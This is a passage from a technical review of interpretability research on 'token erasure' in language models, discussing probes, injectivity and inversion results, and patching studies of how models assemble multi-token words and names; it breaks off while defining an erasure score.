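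## Judging whether the information is gone or only harder to read

Feucht and colleagues write that last tokens "forget about" the tokens before them, and that "Star" and "Wars" "may be overwritten" as the model forms the concept of the film. Their measurements show only that a linear probe predicts these tokens less accurately. At least three changes in the hidden state could cause this drop in accuracy.

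A probe could fail to recover "Star" from the hidden state at "Wars" for three reasons. The information may have been destroyed, so that the state is the same whatever token came before and no method can recover "Star" from it. It may have been re-encoded, so that the state still depends on "Star" but in a direction or a non-linear form that this probe can't detect. Or it may be masked, so that the trace of "Star" is still in the directions the probe uses but is weak relative to new content.

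In the earlier toy example, the hidden state at "Wars" was (2, 1), and the probe's rows for "Star", "Cold" and "the" were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so the probe predicted "Star". If later layers mask this information by adding (0, 3), the state becomes (2, 4) and the probe gives "Cold" 88 per cent, although the 2 that pointed to "Star" has not changed. The layers could instead re-encode the information in a non-linear form, so that the state's two numbers have the same sign after "Star", as in (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and opposite signs after "Cold". Anyone who knows this rule can tell the two cases apart, but no linear probe can, because a matrix that scores "Star" above "Cold" at (1, 1) must score "Cold" above "Star" at (−1, −1). If the layers destroyed the information, the state would be the same in both cases, say (0, 3).

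### Tests that would separate them

New probes and an intervention should give different results depending on whether the information is gone or only harder to read. The intervention deletes the directions that the original probe reads from the hidden state, then has the model write out the name using only the edited state.

| | Linear probe trained only on last tokens | Non-linear probe | Writing the name from the state alone |
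|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Can only guess | Can only guess | Fails with or without the deletion |
| Re-encoding | Succeeds if the new form is linear | Succeeds | Works with or without the deletion |
| Masking | Improves, most of all if the new content is similar across names | Adds little to the linear probe | Works until the deletion |

Familiar names complicate all of these tests. A state that represents the film *Star Wars* implies that the previous token was "Star", even if it retains no other information about that token. A large probe could learn such links name by name, so probes should be tested on names that were not in their training data. The model has already learned these links. If it can write "Star Wars" from the state at "Wars", the state has not lost "Star", but it may encode that token only through the identity of the whole name, which would be an extreme kind of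 re-encoding.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published either of the probe tests or the deletion test for last tokens. Busigin and Pinter intervened on the activations of split words, but their aim was to find out how a model builds a word, not whether its tokens remain identifiable afterwards.

Non-linear probes can sometimes read information that linear probes miss. *States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024) used probes to read the digits of running sums from the hidden states of a model with about 80 layers. Between layers 50 and 65, the accuracy of single-layer probes dropped to nearly zero, while the accuracy of multi-layer probes rose sharply. Someone using only single-layer probes might have concluded that the model had discarded the sums.

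A non-linear probe needs a control, though, because it can learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the hidden state. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), two-layer probes were tested on a task about the colours of objects. In six models, the right answer was among the probe's top ten in 82 to 88 per cent of cases. But the same kind of probe scored 88 to 99 per cent on a control task, so its success on the real one is little evidence that the hidden states encode colour.

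### Why different texts give different hidden states

Destruction is the easiest of the three to rule out. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that standard transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that they give different texts different hidden states at the last position. The result applies to names anywhere in a document, because later tokens can't affect a hidden state and the text up to "Wars" can be treated as a complete text.

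The proof takes two different texts, $s$ and $s'$, and asks which settings of the model's weights $\theta$ would make their hidden states $r$ coincide. These are the settings at which the squared distance

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

is zero. The operations in the model (matrix multiplication, softmax, normalization and smooth activation functions) are all real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness, so $D$ is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it. For example, $\theta^2 - 3\theta + 2$ is zero only at 1 and 2, and a number drawn at random from an interval has probability zero of being either.

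It remains to find one setting of the weights where $D$ is not zero. If the texts end in different tokens, one can choose weights that reduce the last hidden state to the last token's embedding plus its position embedding. If they differ only earlier, one can make an attention head attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copy the information there. Training starts from random weights, so with probability one the weights avoid the thin set where $D$ is zero. Gradient descent doesn't move them onto it either, because a training step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but almost never flattens a region with volume into one with no volume. Since there are finitely many texts up to a given length, the result holds for all of them at once.

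This theorem concerns the final layer, while the drop in Llama-2-7b is over by about layer 9. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to each layer separately. At any given layer, either some pair of texts has the same representation for every possible setting of the weights, or almost no setting gives any two texts the same representation. The embedding layer is an example of the first case, because "Wars" has the same embedding whatever comes before it. This obstacle disappears once attention has carried information between positions. However, the proof assumes exact real numbers, and von Strauss notes that it doesn't cover common practices such as gradient clipping and low-precision training, so tests on real models are still needed.

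Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts and compared the last-token states of every pair, about five billion in all. They found no two states closer than their threshold of $10^{-6}$ in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. Hidden states also get longer with depth, so these growing distances don't show that deeper layers separate texts better. When von Strauss corrected for length, the separation stayed roughly the same across layers.

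In a second test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. They report making more than 343 billion comparisons per model and again finding no collisions. That is ten times the number of token pairs in the vocabulary of Gemma 3 1B, one of the two models they tested, so they probably compared only extensions of the same prompt, which would test the current token thoroughly but not the preceding ones. They did not examine names separately in either test.

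Rounding can produce collisions. Von Strauss found none in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Destroyed information is therefore very unlikely to explain the drop at ordinary precision. But two distinct states can differ too slightly or too irregularly for a probe to use the difference.

### Rebuilding a text from its hidden states

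Nikolaou and colleagues also turned their theorem into an algorithm called SipIt. It requires the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so SipIt runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token in place, tries candidates for the second position, and continues this way to the end of the text. A text of $T$ tokens takes at most $T \times |V|$ trials, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size.

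In practice, SipIt needs far fewer trials because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. SipIt also recovered every token from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, trying only about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary at each step.

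Given "Star Wars", however, SipIt would identify "Star" from the hidden state at "Star" and "Wars" from the hidden state at "Wars", so it never has to recover "Star" from the state at "Wars". Nikolaou and colleagues say one could in principle recover a whole text from its final state, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

Brute force could recover a single preceding token. Someone who knew the rest of the text could replace "Star" with each of Llama-2-7b's 32,000 tokens and compare the resulting states at "Wars" with the original state. Injectivity implies that only "Star" would match exactly. But this requires running the early layers repeatedly on different inputs, which the later layers cannot do.

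Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is correct in their sense of information, but the information can still become harder to read linearly. A linear probe works only if the trace of "Star" points in roughly the same direction in many contexts and is strong enough to outweigh everything else, and injectivity doesn't guarantee either condition. Information that is harder to read linearly could also be harder for the model to use, because an attention head extracts content from another position through a matrix, much as a linear probe does.

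A hidden state can be unique to its text and still be of little use for reconstructing it, as Badger (2026) shows in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*. Badger trained a decoder to reconstruct texts of up to 512 tokens from the final hidden state of their last token. For a small transformer trained to predict the next token, the decoder got 5.0 per cent of the tokens right, hardly more than the 4.7 per cent for an untrained one. For a transformer trained to reproduce its input, the decoder got 33.5 per cent right. Recovering hundreds of tokens is much harder than recovering one neighbour, so these figures don't show how much information survives at the last token of a name.

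### What inversion adds on GPT-2

In a later study of inversion, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also used the states at every position, taken from the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Their method adjusts a free vector by gradient descent until the model turns it into the right hidden state, then looks for a real token near that vector. They recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly with the standard settings and 97.5 per cent with the most thorough settings.

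They attribute the improvement to a longer list of candidate tokens, but they also doubled the number of optimization steps, and doubling the steps alone raised the rate to about 84 per cent. SipIt recovered all of the first 100 prompts and was 27 to 47 times faster, so the slower method adds no new evidence that inversion is possible.

Most inversion errors involved very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, while names and technical terms seldom failed. Linear probes showed almost the reverse pattern at the ends of names. Common tokens have embeddings that lie close together, so a small inaccuracy in the inversion leads to the wrong token. Linear probes do better on common tokens because they train on thousands of examples of them. Ease of inversion therefore doesn't reliably predict how easily a linear probe can read a hidden state.

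The errors also show that hidden states depend measurably on earlier tokens. After the method chose a wrong token, the states it computed for later positions no longer matched the real ones. By the end of the prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than in prompts without errors.

### What a model can write from the last token alone

Two studies used an intervention similar to the one described above, but without deleting anything. They moved a last token's hidden state into a new prompt that didn't contain the original word or name. The model could not attend to the earlier tokens, so its output had to come from that vector and its own weights.

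Kaplan and colleagues used the prompt "Repeat this word twice" and replaced the word with the hidden state from its last token. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7b reproduced 64 per cent of multi-token words in full. For 22.6 per cent of the words, no layer's state worked. The model could therefore recover the earlier tokens of most words from the last token's state, even in layers where the linear probes lose accuracy.

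*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* did the same for names, using a trained vector instead of the written instruction. The best models reproduced up to 65 per cent of names exactly. Part of this was guesswork, since Phi-2, one of the best, reproduced 33 per cent from the last token's embedding alone. Some names had only one token, and in others the last token may have been enough to suggest the rest. The model's layers therefore account for about half of the successes.

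The mistakes suggest what the hidden state holds. Phi-2 turned "Rangoon" into "Yangon", another name for the same city, and "Kim Pan Keun" into "Lee Dong-kook", another Korean name. In these cases, the state seems to have conveyed what the name referred to, or at least what kind of thing, but not its tokens. Other mistakes look like surviving fragments in the wrong order, such as "GLIS" for "IGLS" and "Hlad" for "Lahd". A name's frequency in ordinary text mattered more than its number of tokens, which fits the idea that the model identifies a familiar name and then spells it from memory.

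The control with random three-token sequences adds little support for this. Phi-2 reproduced only 9 per cent of them, but it reproduced at most 19 per cent even when it only had to copy them from the original text. Writing out an arbitrary sequence is evidently hard for the model, so the 9 per cent is a poor measure of how much of the sequence the hidden state contained.

Both studies are evidence against complete destruction of the information, at least for common words and names. They don't show whether the information is re-encoded or masked, because a model might be able to spell out a name in either case.

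### Meaning and written form in the same hidden state

Other work asks whether a hidden state keeps a word's written form apart from its meaning. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, took the hidden states of words at their last tokens in Llama-2-7b. They passed these through the weights of two groups of 80 attention heads: concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of an earlier word, and token induction heads, which copy its exact tokens. Each head $k$ reads a hidden state through a matrix $V_k$ and writes its output through another, $O_k$. Adding up the products for a group gives a single matrix,

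$$L = \sum_{k} O_k V_k$$

and $Lh$ is roughly the part of the hidden state $h$ that those heads would copy.

They tested the results with analogies. Athens − Greece + China, for example, works if the resulting vector is closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task. Accuracy was 80 per cent with the concept heads' matrix and 47 per cent with the raw hidden states. The token heads' matrix worked best for changes in written form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. They gave the results for individual tasks only as plots. Reducing the matrices to 256 of their 4,096 dimensions did not lower accuracy, so the relevant information occupies a small part of the hidden state.

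The jump from 47 to 80 per cent resembles masking, in that other content had been obscuring the relations between the words. But a comparison of raw vectors weighs all their dimensions, whereas a trained probe can learn to ignore the irrelevant ones. Nor can the new matrix reveal anything that is out of reach for every linear probe. If a probe $W$ can read a token from $Lh$, then the product $WL$ can read it from $h$:

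$$W(Lh) = (WL)h$$

Applying the token heads' matrix to the last tokens of names could therefore show that the original probes tested the wrong direction. The published test doesn't establish this, because many of its words are common enough to be single tokens and it doesn't report separate results for multi-token words. It shows that the last token of a word carries information about the word's written form, but not that "Wars" still carries the written form of "Star".

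### Spelling information at the word and at the answer

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, looked for information about spelling in 16 models from seven families. They placed a word in a sentence that contained no question about it and trained linear probes to predict its letters from the hidden states at its tokens. In all 16 models, the probes predicted the first, last and most frequent letters better than guesses based on simpler facts, such as the word's length. About 70 per cent of this advantage was already present in the token embeddings.

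The last token was more useful for identifying the word's last letter than the average of all its tokens, beating guessing by 31 percentage points compared with 18. The average was more useful for identifying the first letter. This pattern would appear if the last token had lost information about the preceding tokens, but also if it had never received much information about their spelling.

Acharya and colleagues write in their limitations that, because of token erasure, measurements at the last token may differ between single-token and multi-token words, which they did not separate. They also did not train non-linear probes, which they suggest might find more spelling information at the word than their linear probes did. Splitting their existing results by number of tokens would be an easy way to test whether erasure affects spelling. If it does, the first letter should become harder to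 read in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word, but not at a single-token word.

When the prompt asked about a letter, a second signal appeared in the later layers at the position where the model gives its answer. In the largest models, this signal was stronger than the one at the word. For the last letter in Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), the advantage over guessing was 43 points at the answer position and 34 at the word. The model may have gathered pieces of spelling from several tokens, worked out the letter when asked, or converted existing information into a form that a linear probe can read. The results are consistent with all three explanations, so the stronger signal is not evidence that the last token had kept the spelling of the whole word.

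### Copying a name from its original tokens

A model that needs the exact tokens of a name can usually get them without relying on the last token's state, because attention can read the hidden state at "Star" in every layer. In the study of names above, Phi-2 reproduced 64 per cent of names from the last token's state alone, but 93 per cent when the original text was also in its context.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, traced this copying in the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. Their prompts gave a name and then asked for it, for instance by saying that Einstein is a friend and asking for the friend's name. They used 50 one-token names and 50 two-token names. When they blocked the answer position from attending to the name but let it attend to the rest of the prompt, almost every answer was wrong, so the words around the name had generally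 not stored it.

The copying took place in the second half of the model. Blocking attention to the name in eight consecutive layers had little effect in the first half but often ruined the answer in the second. The most important layers were those around layer 20 and near the end. The position of a name must therefore still identify it about 55 per cent of the way through Qwen3-8B, whereas the drop in Llama-2-7b ends after 31 per cent. But He and colleagues used only one-token names in the experiments that allowed access to the name in just a few layers, and they also accepted other names for the same person as correct.

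In another experiment, they let the answer position attend to the name but blocked all the other words in the prompt from attending to it. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". It had kept the person's identity without the exact wording, much as Phi-2 had kept the city without the name "Rangoon".

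He et al. always blocked both tokens of a two-token name together, so these results don't show whether the last token of a name retains information about the earlier ones. To write "Emily Dickinson", the model could take both words from the state at "Dickinson", or each from its own position. Blocking attention to "Emily" alone would distinguish these possibilities, provided that no token other than these two carried the first name. The model might still infer "Emily" from the surname of such a famous poet, so the test would need invented people whose first names the model could not guess.

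## Linking the drop to the assembly of words in early layers

Feucht and colleagues call token erasure a "footprint" because they think detokenization leaves it behind. Several studies support the idea that the model assembles words at their last tokens in the early layers, but no one has directly tested whether this assembly causes the drop.

### Comparing a split word with the whole word

The most detailed causal evidence about assembly comes from Busigin and Pinter, who worked mainly with Llama-2-7b. They collected 8,933 English words that its tokenizer encodes as single tokens, and ran the model on each word both whole and split into pieces. For example, "poor" is normally one token, `_poor`, but one can also feed the model `_po` followed by `or`. If the model assembles the pieces successfully, its hidden state at `or` should end up close to its hidden state at `_poor`.

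They measured closeness with cosine similarity,

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert h' \rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They compared the states after layer 30, the second-to-last layer. Similarity at this depth is a good guide to behaviour. In the fifth of split words with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the whole word 78 per cent of the time. In the lowest fifth, it matched 24 per cent of the time.

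To find the parts of the network that assemble tokens into words, Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones that shared a token. In 6,409 pairs, only the first token differed. For example, `_po` and `or` reach a similarity of 0.91 with "poor", but `_err` and `or` reach only 0.48 with "error". In another 6,254 pairs, only the second token differed, as in "folder" (0.94) and "food" (0.51), both split after "fo".

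They then used activation patching, which means copying an internal activation from one run of a model into another. They took the output of one component at the last token of the successful split, put it in the same place in the failed run, and let the model finish. If that component matters, the model's final state for `_err` and `or` should now resemble "poor". They reported the share of the gap that each patch closed:

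$$g = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

Here $c$ is the similarity to the whole-word state of the successful word. In the pairs with different first tokens, patching the output of layer-1 attention raised the average $c$ from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful runs. The patch therefore closed 53 per cent of the gap (0.25 of 0.47).

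### What attention and the MLP each contribute

No other single component had such a large effect in those pairs. When the second tokens differed instead, patching layer-1 attention closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while patching the layer-1 MLP closed 53 per cent. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention carries information about the first token to the last position, where the MLP combines it with the last token. This would explain why patching attention had little effect in these pairs, since the first token was the same in both runs.

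Neither patch closes much more than half the gap, so layer 1 is not solely responsible. Deleting the output of the layer-1 MLP lowered the similarity of successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78, and deleting the output of the layer-0 MLP lowered it by a similar amount.

Early attention also moves information between ordinary neighbouring words, so the effect might have been unrelated to assembling words. As a control, Busigin and Pinter patched layer-1 attention in 1,000 sequences of two ordinary words, such as "the cat" and "a cat". "The cat" has no single-token version, so they measured similarity to the final state of the run that supplied the patch. By this measure, the patch closed 6.2 per cent of the gap for ordinary word pairs and 50.8 per cent for split words.

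The control leaves out names made of ordinary words, such as "Star Wars", although many of the names in the erasure tests are of this kind. "Star Wars" consists of two words, like "the cat", but it names one thing, like a split word. If layer-1 attention had a large effect on such names, that would suggest that the model assembles them in the same way as split words.

Three attention heads account for most of the attention effect and together close 39 per cent of the gap. Their output points only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine of 0.053. Attention therefore seems to provide some information about the word, which the MLP then uses.

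Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the output of the layer-1 MLP by factors from 0 to 4. Similarity rose smoothly until the factor reached 1, its normal value, and then declined. They argue that this rules out a discrete lookup, in which the MLP either retrieves a stored word or doesn't. But the curve appears to be an average over many words. If each word switched on abruptly at a different factor, the average could still look smooth.

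### Longer words and other models

Information about a word's first token takes more layers to reach the last token when the word is longer. Busigin and Pinter used pairs such as "anticipation" and "participation", split so that only `_ant` and `_part` differed. They patched the whole hidden state at the last token, one layer at a time, and looked for the first layer at which this closed 80 per cent of the gap. It was layer 2 for two-token words and layer 6 for six-token words. A third token added about three layers, but each further token added less than one.

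The tokens in between relay information from the first token to the last. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the hidden state at a middle token with the state from the failed run, similarity at the last token fell. The middle token itself was the same in both runs, so its position must have been passing on information about the first token. Each middle position passed it on for only two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each step along the word. Replacing all the middle states at once lowered similarity by up to 9 per cent in three-token words and 21 per cent in five-token words.

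Relays could complicate the erasure tests at offsets −2 and −3. If information about the first token reaches the last one partly through other positions, it may arrive mixed with information about the tokens there. A linear probe might then decode it poorly even if nothing erased it afterwards.

Both stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but at different depths. For six of the models, the table gives the first layer at which patching the last token's state closed 80 per cent of the gap.

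| Model | Position encoding | Number of layers | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7b | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9b | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Rotary encoding and ALiBi build the distance between two tokens into attention, whereas learned absolute encoding gives each position its own vector. Busigin and Pinter suggest that with rotary encoding a head can pick out the preceding token in one step, while the other models must first identify that token. They have not tested this explanation, but for two-token words, all six rotary models reached 80 per cent by layer 3, while the five models with learned encoding took until layers 5 to 10.

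Both models in the erasure study use rotary encoding, unlike OPT-6.7B and GPT-2 XL. If the drop depends on the assembly of words, it should come several layers later in those two models than in Llama-2-7b.

### A preference in GPT-2's weights

Assembly requires attention to the right earlier tokens, and GPT-2 already has a tendency to do this in its first layer. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found it by analysing the weights of the 12-layer version without running the model on any text. The input to GPT-2's first layer is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so one can split each attention score into separate terms. The term that compares the two tokens is

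$$T_{ij} = \frac{e_i\, W\, e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j}$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of the current and the earlier token, $W$ comes from the weights of one attention head, and the $\sigma$ terms come from normalization. A large value makes the head more likely to attend from token $i$ to token $j$.

For the current token "iens", head 7 gives its two highest scores, out of 50,257 tokens, to `_sap` and `Al`, forming "sapiens" and "Aliens". For `_Jackson`, its top three are `_Peter`, `_Jesse` and `_Michael`. Kamoda and colleagues also checked how well each head's scores picked out token pairs that are frequent in web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88, and the other eleven heads ranged from 0.29 to 0.81. Position-dependent terms added a preference for nearby tokens.

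Frequent pairs are not always words or names, so the measure indicates assembly only roughly. Kamoda and colleagues point out that the model would also have to switch off attention to nearby tokens for single-token words, which need no assembly, and they did not find out how it might do so. The first layer is probably only a small part of the process. Busigin and Pinter closed only 2.3 per cent of the gap in the two larger GPT-2 models they tested when they patched the last token's state after the second layer.

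### Whole words at the last token

Kaplan and colleagues found a similar sequence in Llama-2-7b, and some of their evidence comes from words that the tokenizer actually splits. They measured how much the last token attends to the first in 5,571 two-token words, and compared this with how much single-token words attend to the token before them. Attention within the two-token words was higher in layers 1 and 2 but lower in layers 3 to 17. The early peak agrees well with the importance of layer-1 attention in the patching experiments.

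Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the last token's state reflects the completion of a real word. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens among them, keeping beginnings and endings in place. A classifier that compares each hidden state with its nearest neighbours told the words from the nonwords with 89 per cent accuracy at layer 13. Most of the separation developed between layers 2 and 6. At the next-to-last token of longer words, accuracy reached only 61 per cent.

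This contrast resembles the one between last and middle tokens in the erasure tests. The nonwords could serve as the invented items that those tests lack.

To test what the MLPs contribute, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". They compared each MLP's output at "ing" with the model's input embeddings and deleted the outputs whose closest match was the whole word. Although this affected only about 5 per cent of the layers, the share of words they could identify from the hidden state fell from 85 to 18 per cent. Deleting the same number of random outputs had little effect. Part of the drop comes from the method itself, because they used the same matching to choose which outputs to delete and to measure the result.

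A second test avoids that problem. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries in two and had the model name each country's capital. Accuracy fell from 88 to 41 per cent when they deleted the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, and to 74 per cent when they deleted random ones. Interfering with assembly therefore harms the model's use of a word. Kaplan and colleagues interpret the MLPs as a store from which the model retrieves words. Busigin and Pinter doubt this kind of lookup, but an erasure pattern could arise with or without it.

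The assembled vector can replace the original tokens. Kaplan and colleagues converted the last-token states of multi-token words into new vocabulary entries for Llama-2-7b, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. With these entries, the model predicted 51.9 per cent of tokens correctly in Wikipedia text, compared with 52.2 per cent before. When they instead built the entries by averaging the embeddings of each word's tokens, the model predicted 47.3 per cent correctly.

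### Whether the drop accompanies assembly or follows it

The next table compares the main events in Llama-2-7b. Busigin and Pinter number layers from 0, as Feucht and colleagues do, so their layer numbers are comparable. Kaplan and colleagues do the same for attention, but their numbers for hidden states may differ from the others by one.

| Layers | What happens at the last token | Source |
|---|---|---|
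| 1 | Attention and the MLP have their largest effects on two-token words | Busigin and Pinter |
| 1–2 | Attention to the preceding piece is unusually high | Kaplan and colleagues |
| 2 | The state is 80 per cent sufficient for a two-token word | Busigin and Pinter |
| 2–6 | The states of words and nonwords separate | Kaplan and colleagues |
| 6 | The state is 80 per cent sufficient for a six-token word | Busigin and Pinter |
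| 1–9 | Probes lose the current and preceding tokens | Feucht and colleagues |
| 15 | The state of an artificially split word most often matches the whole word's embedding | Kaplan and colleagues |

For a two-token word, most of the interval over which Feucht and colleagues measure erasure comes after layer 2, so erasure would mainly follow assembly. For a six-token word, assembly takes up much of that interval, so erasure and assembly would overlap.

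However, reaching 80 per cent at layer 2 means only that the state there contains enough for the later layers to produce most of the right result. Those layers may still be building the word's representation. Its match with the whole word's embedding keeps improving until layer 15, so by that measure, assembly continues after the drop has ended.

Existing data could help test whether the drop happens only after a word is assembled. Patching suggests that three-token words take about three layers longer to assemble than two-token words, so if the drop follows assembly, it should also come about three layers later for them. Feucht and colleagues plotted two-token and three-token subjects separately but gave no layer-by-layer figures. Their probes could measure the delay directly, preferably on words that end in the same token.

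### Why assembly might make tokens harder to read

One possible mechanism is displacement, in which the whole word replaces its last piece in the hidden state. Kaplan and colleagues split "cats" into `ca` and `ts` and looked for the input embedding that best matched the state at `ts`. At layer 15, the best match was the whole word for more than 80 per cent of such splits. This matching procedure is a linear probe for the current token, with the input embeddings as its rows. When it returns "cats", it does not return `ts`, so successful assembly makes the current token unreadable to this probe.

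This is the closest published link between assembly and erasure, but it has two weaknesses. The match is best at layer 15, well after the drop found by the trained probes. More importantly, a word like "northeastern" has no token of its own in Llama-2-7b, so a probe has no whole-word token to predict instead of `astern`. The word's hidden state would have to move away from `astern` in some other direction.

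The attention pattern suggests a different mechanism for the preceding tokens. From layer 3 onwards, the last token of a two-token word attends less to the piece before it than a single-token word attends to its predecessor. If the model stops adding information about the first piece while the MLPs keep adding other information, the information about that piece should become relatively weaker. At single-token words, continued attention to the previous token could help preserve information about it. This would fit the high previous-token accuracy for one-token subjects, but it would not explain why the current token also becomes unreadable.

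The drop could also come from processing that happens after the model recognizes a name. Subject enrichment adds related facts at the same position, and these could mask the tokens even if assembly had left them readable. Erasure would then still mark the ends of familiar names, but it would be only indirect evidence of assembly.

### Heads that copy whole concepts

If the last token holds an assembled word, later layers should be able to use the word from that position. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) gives evidence that they do. Feucht and colleagues scored every head to find the concept and token induction heads described above (concept copiers and token copiers for short).

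Their test for concept copiers uses a prompt made up of random tokens, a name, the same random tokens again, and the first token of the name. For "waxwing", split into `w`, `ax` and `wing`, the prompt ends in `w`. In a second version, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They then inserted one head's output from the first version into the second, at the position just before the final `w`. A head's concept copying score is the average amount by which this raises the probability of `ax`. Since `ax` is two steps ahead of that position, a head that promotes it may be carrying the whole word.

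In Llama-2-7b, heads with higher concept copying scores tended to attend more to the last tokens of names, with a correlation of 0.44. The correlation between token copying scores and attention to the next token to be copied was 0.63. But individual concept heads have tiny effects. The highest concept copying score in Llama-2-7b was 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point, roughly ten times the second highest.

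Disabling many heads at once gives stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues gave the model a list of ten words and had it complete a parallel list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. They disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the top concept copiers reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on exact copying. Disabling the top token copiers ruined the copying of random tokens but left the other tasks largely intact. With 32 token copiers disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated word for word.

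Pythia-6.9b was an exception, because disabling its token copiers also made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues note that it was trained on far less text than the other models, and suggest that the two kinds of copying may not have fully separated in it.

In another experiment, they copied the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. Llama-2-7b then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. The information these heads carry therefore seems largely independent of the original tokens, which agrees with the later work on concept and token subspaces.

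This division of labour would make erasure relatively harmless, because token heads can still copy the exact pieces from their own positions. But these experiments don't show that erasure is necessary. The concept heads might work just as well if the last token's state contained readable traces of "Star" and "Wars".

### The tests that are missing

All the evidence from patching and from deleting MLP outputs concerns words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole. Busigin and Pinter's method requires a single-token form for comparison, but the multi-token words in which Feucht and colleagues found erasure have none. The difference may matter, because "northeastern" always appears in training as the same four pieces, whereas "poor" would rarely if ever appear as `_po` and `or`. A model could therefore have learned a specific response to the first sequence but not to the second.

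In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test by giving three models multiple-choice questions with the text split into single letters. They measured the share of the normal tokens that appeared among the five best matches for any hidden state in a layer. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B recovered up to 97 per cent of the tokens and lost 3.5 points of accuracy compared with normal text. Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70 per cent and lost 35.8 points. But Qwen2.5-7B recovered only 54 per cent and lost 2.3 points, so the recovery score does not explain differences between model families.

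Yang and colleagues then interfered with recovery in two ways. First, they subtracted the direction associated with each normal token from the hidden states at its letters. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in early layers but hardly changed when they started in late layers. Second, they blocked attention between letters of the same token in early layers, which reduced both recovery and accuracy. These results are further evidence that models need to assemble words. However, they did not check whether the letters became harder to read as the words emerged, or whether blocking attention kept the letters readable.

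As of December 2026, no one appears to have shown that blocking assembly removes erasure, or that blocking erasure harms a model's understanding of words. The first test is feasible with existing tools, but researchers would need to confirm beforehand that artificially split words show erasure at all. They could then take a successful split in Llama-2-7b, replace its layer-1 attention output with that of a failed split, and apply the published erasure probes from layer 1 to layer 9. If assembly causes erasure, the last token should stay more readable than in the untouched run. Results from the probe for the preceding token would be harder to interpret, because the replacement also brings in information about a different first token.

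One could block erasure by taking the parts of the hidden state that the probes read and holding them at their layer-1 strength until layer 9. The test would then ask the model questions about the word or name, such as the capital of a country whose name the tokenizer splits. Because the answers would measure success, the test would not need a whole-word state for comparison and would also work for names with no single-token form. Changes of the same size in random directions would serve as a control. If blocking erasure did no more damage than the random changes, the model would probably not need erasure to understand the name, even if assembly normally produces erasure.

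## Scoring a span by how much is erased

Erasure could be a useful sign of a model's lexical items even if the model does not need erasure to understand them. Feucht and colleagues used the pattern from their probing tests to define an erasure score, ψ, for any span of consecutive tokens. They wanted the score to be high for lexical items such as "Calgary" (`_Cal`, `g`, `ary`) and lower for arbitrary spans such as `_go`, `_to`, `_Cal`, `g`.

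### The drop for one token

The score is built from a quantity called δ (delta), which measures how much harder it becomes to read one token from one hidden state. Let $P_i^{(\ell)}(t+i)$ be the probability that the probe $p_i^{(\ell)}$ gives to the correct token at position $t+i$ when it reads the hidden state at position $t$. Then

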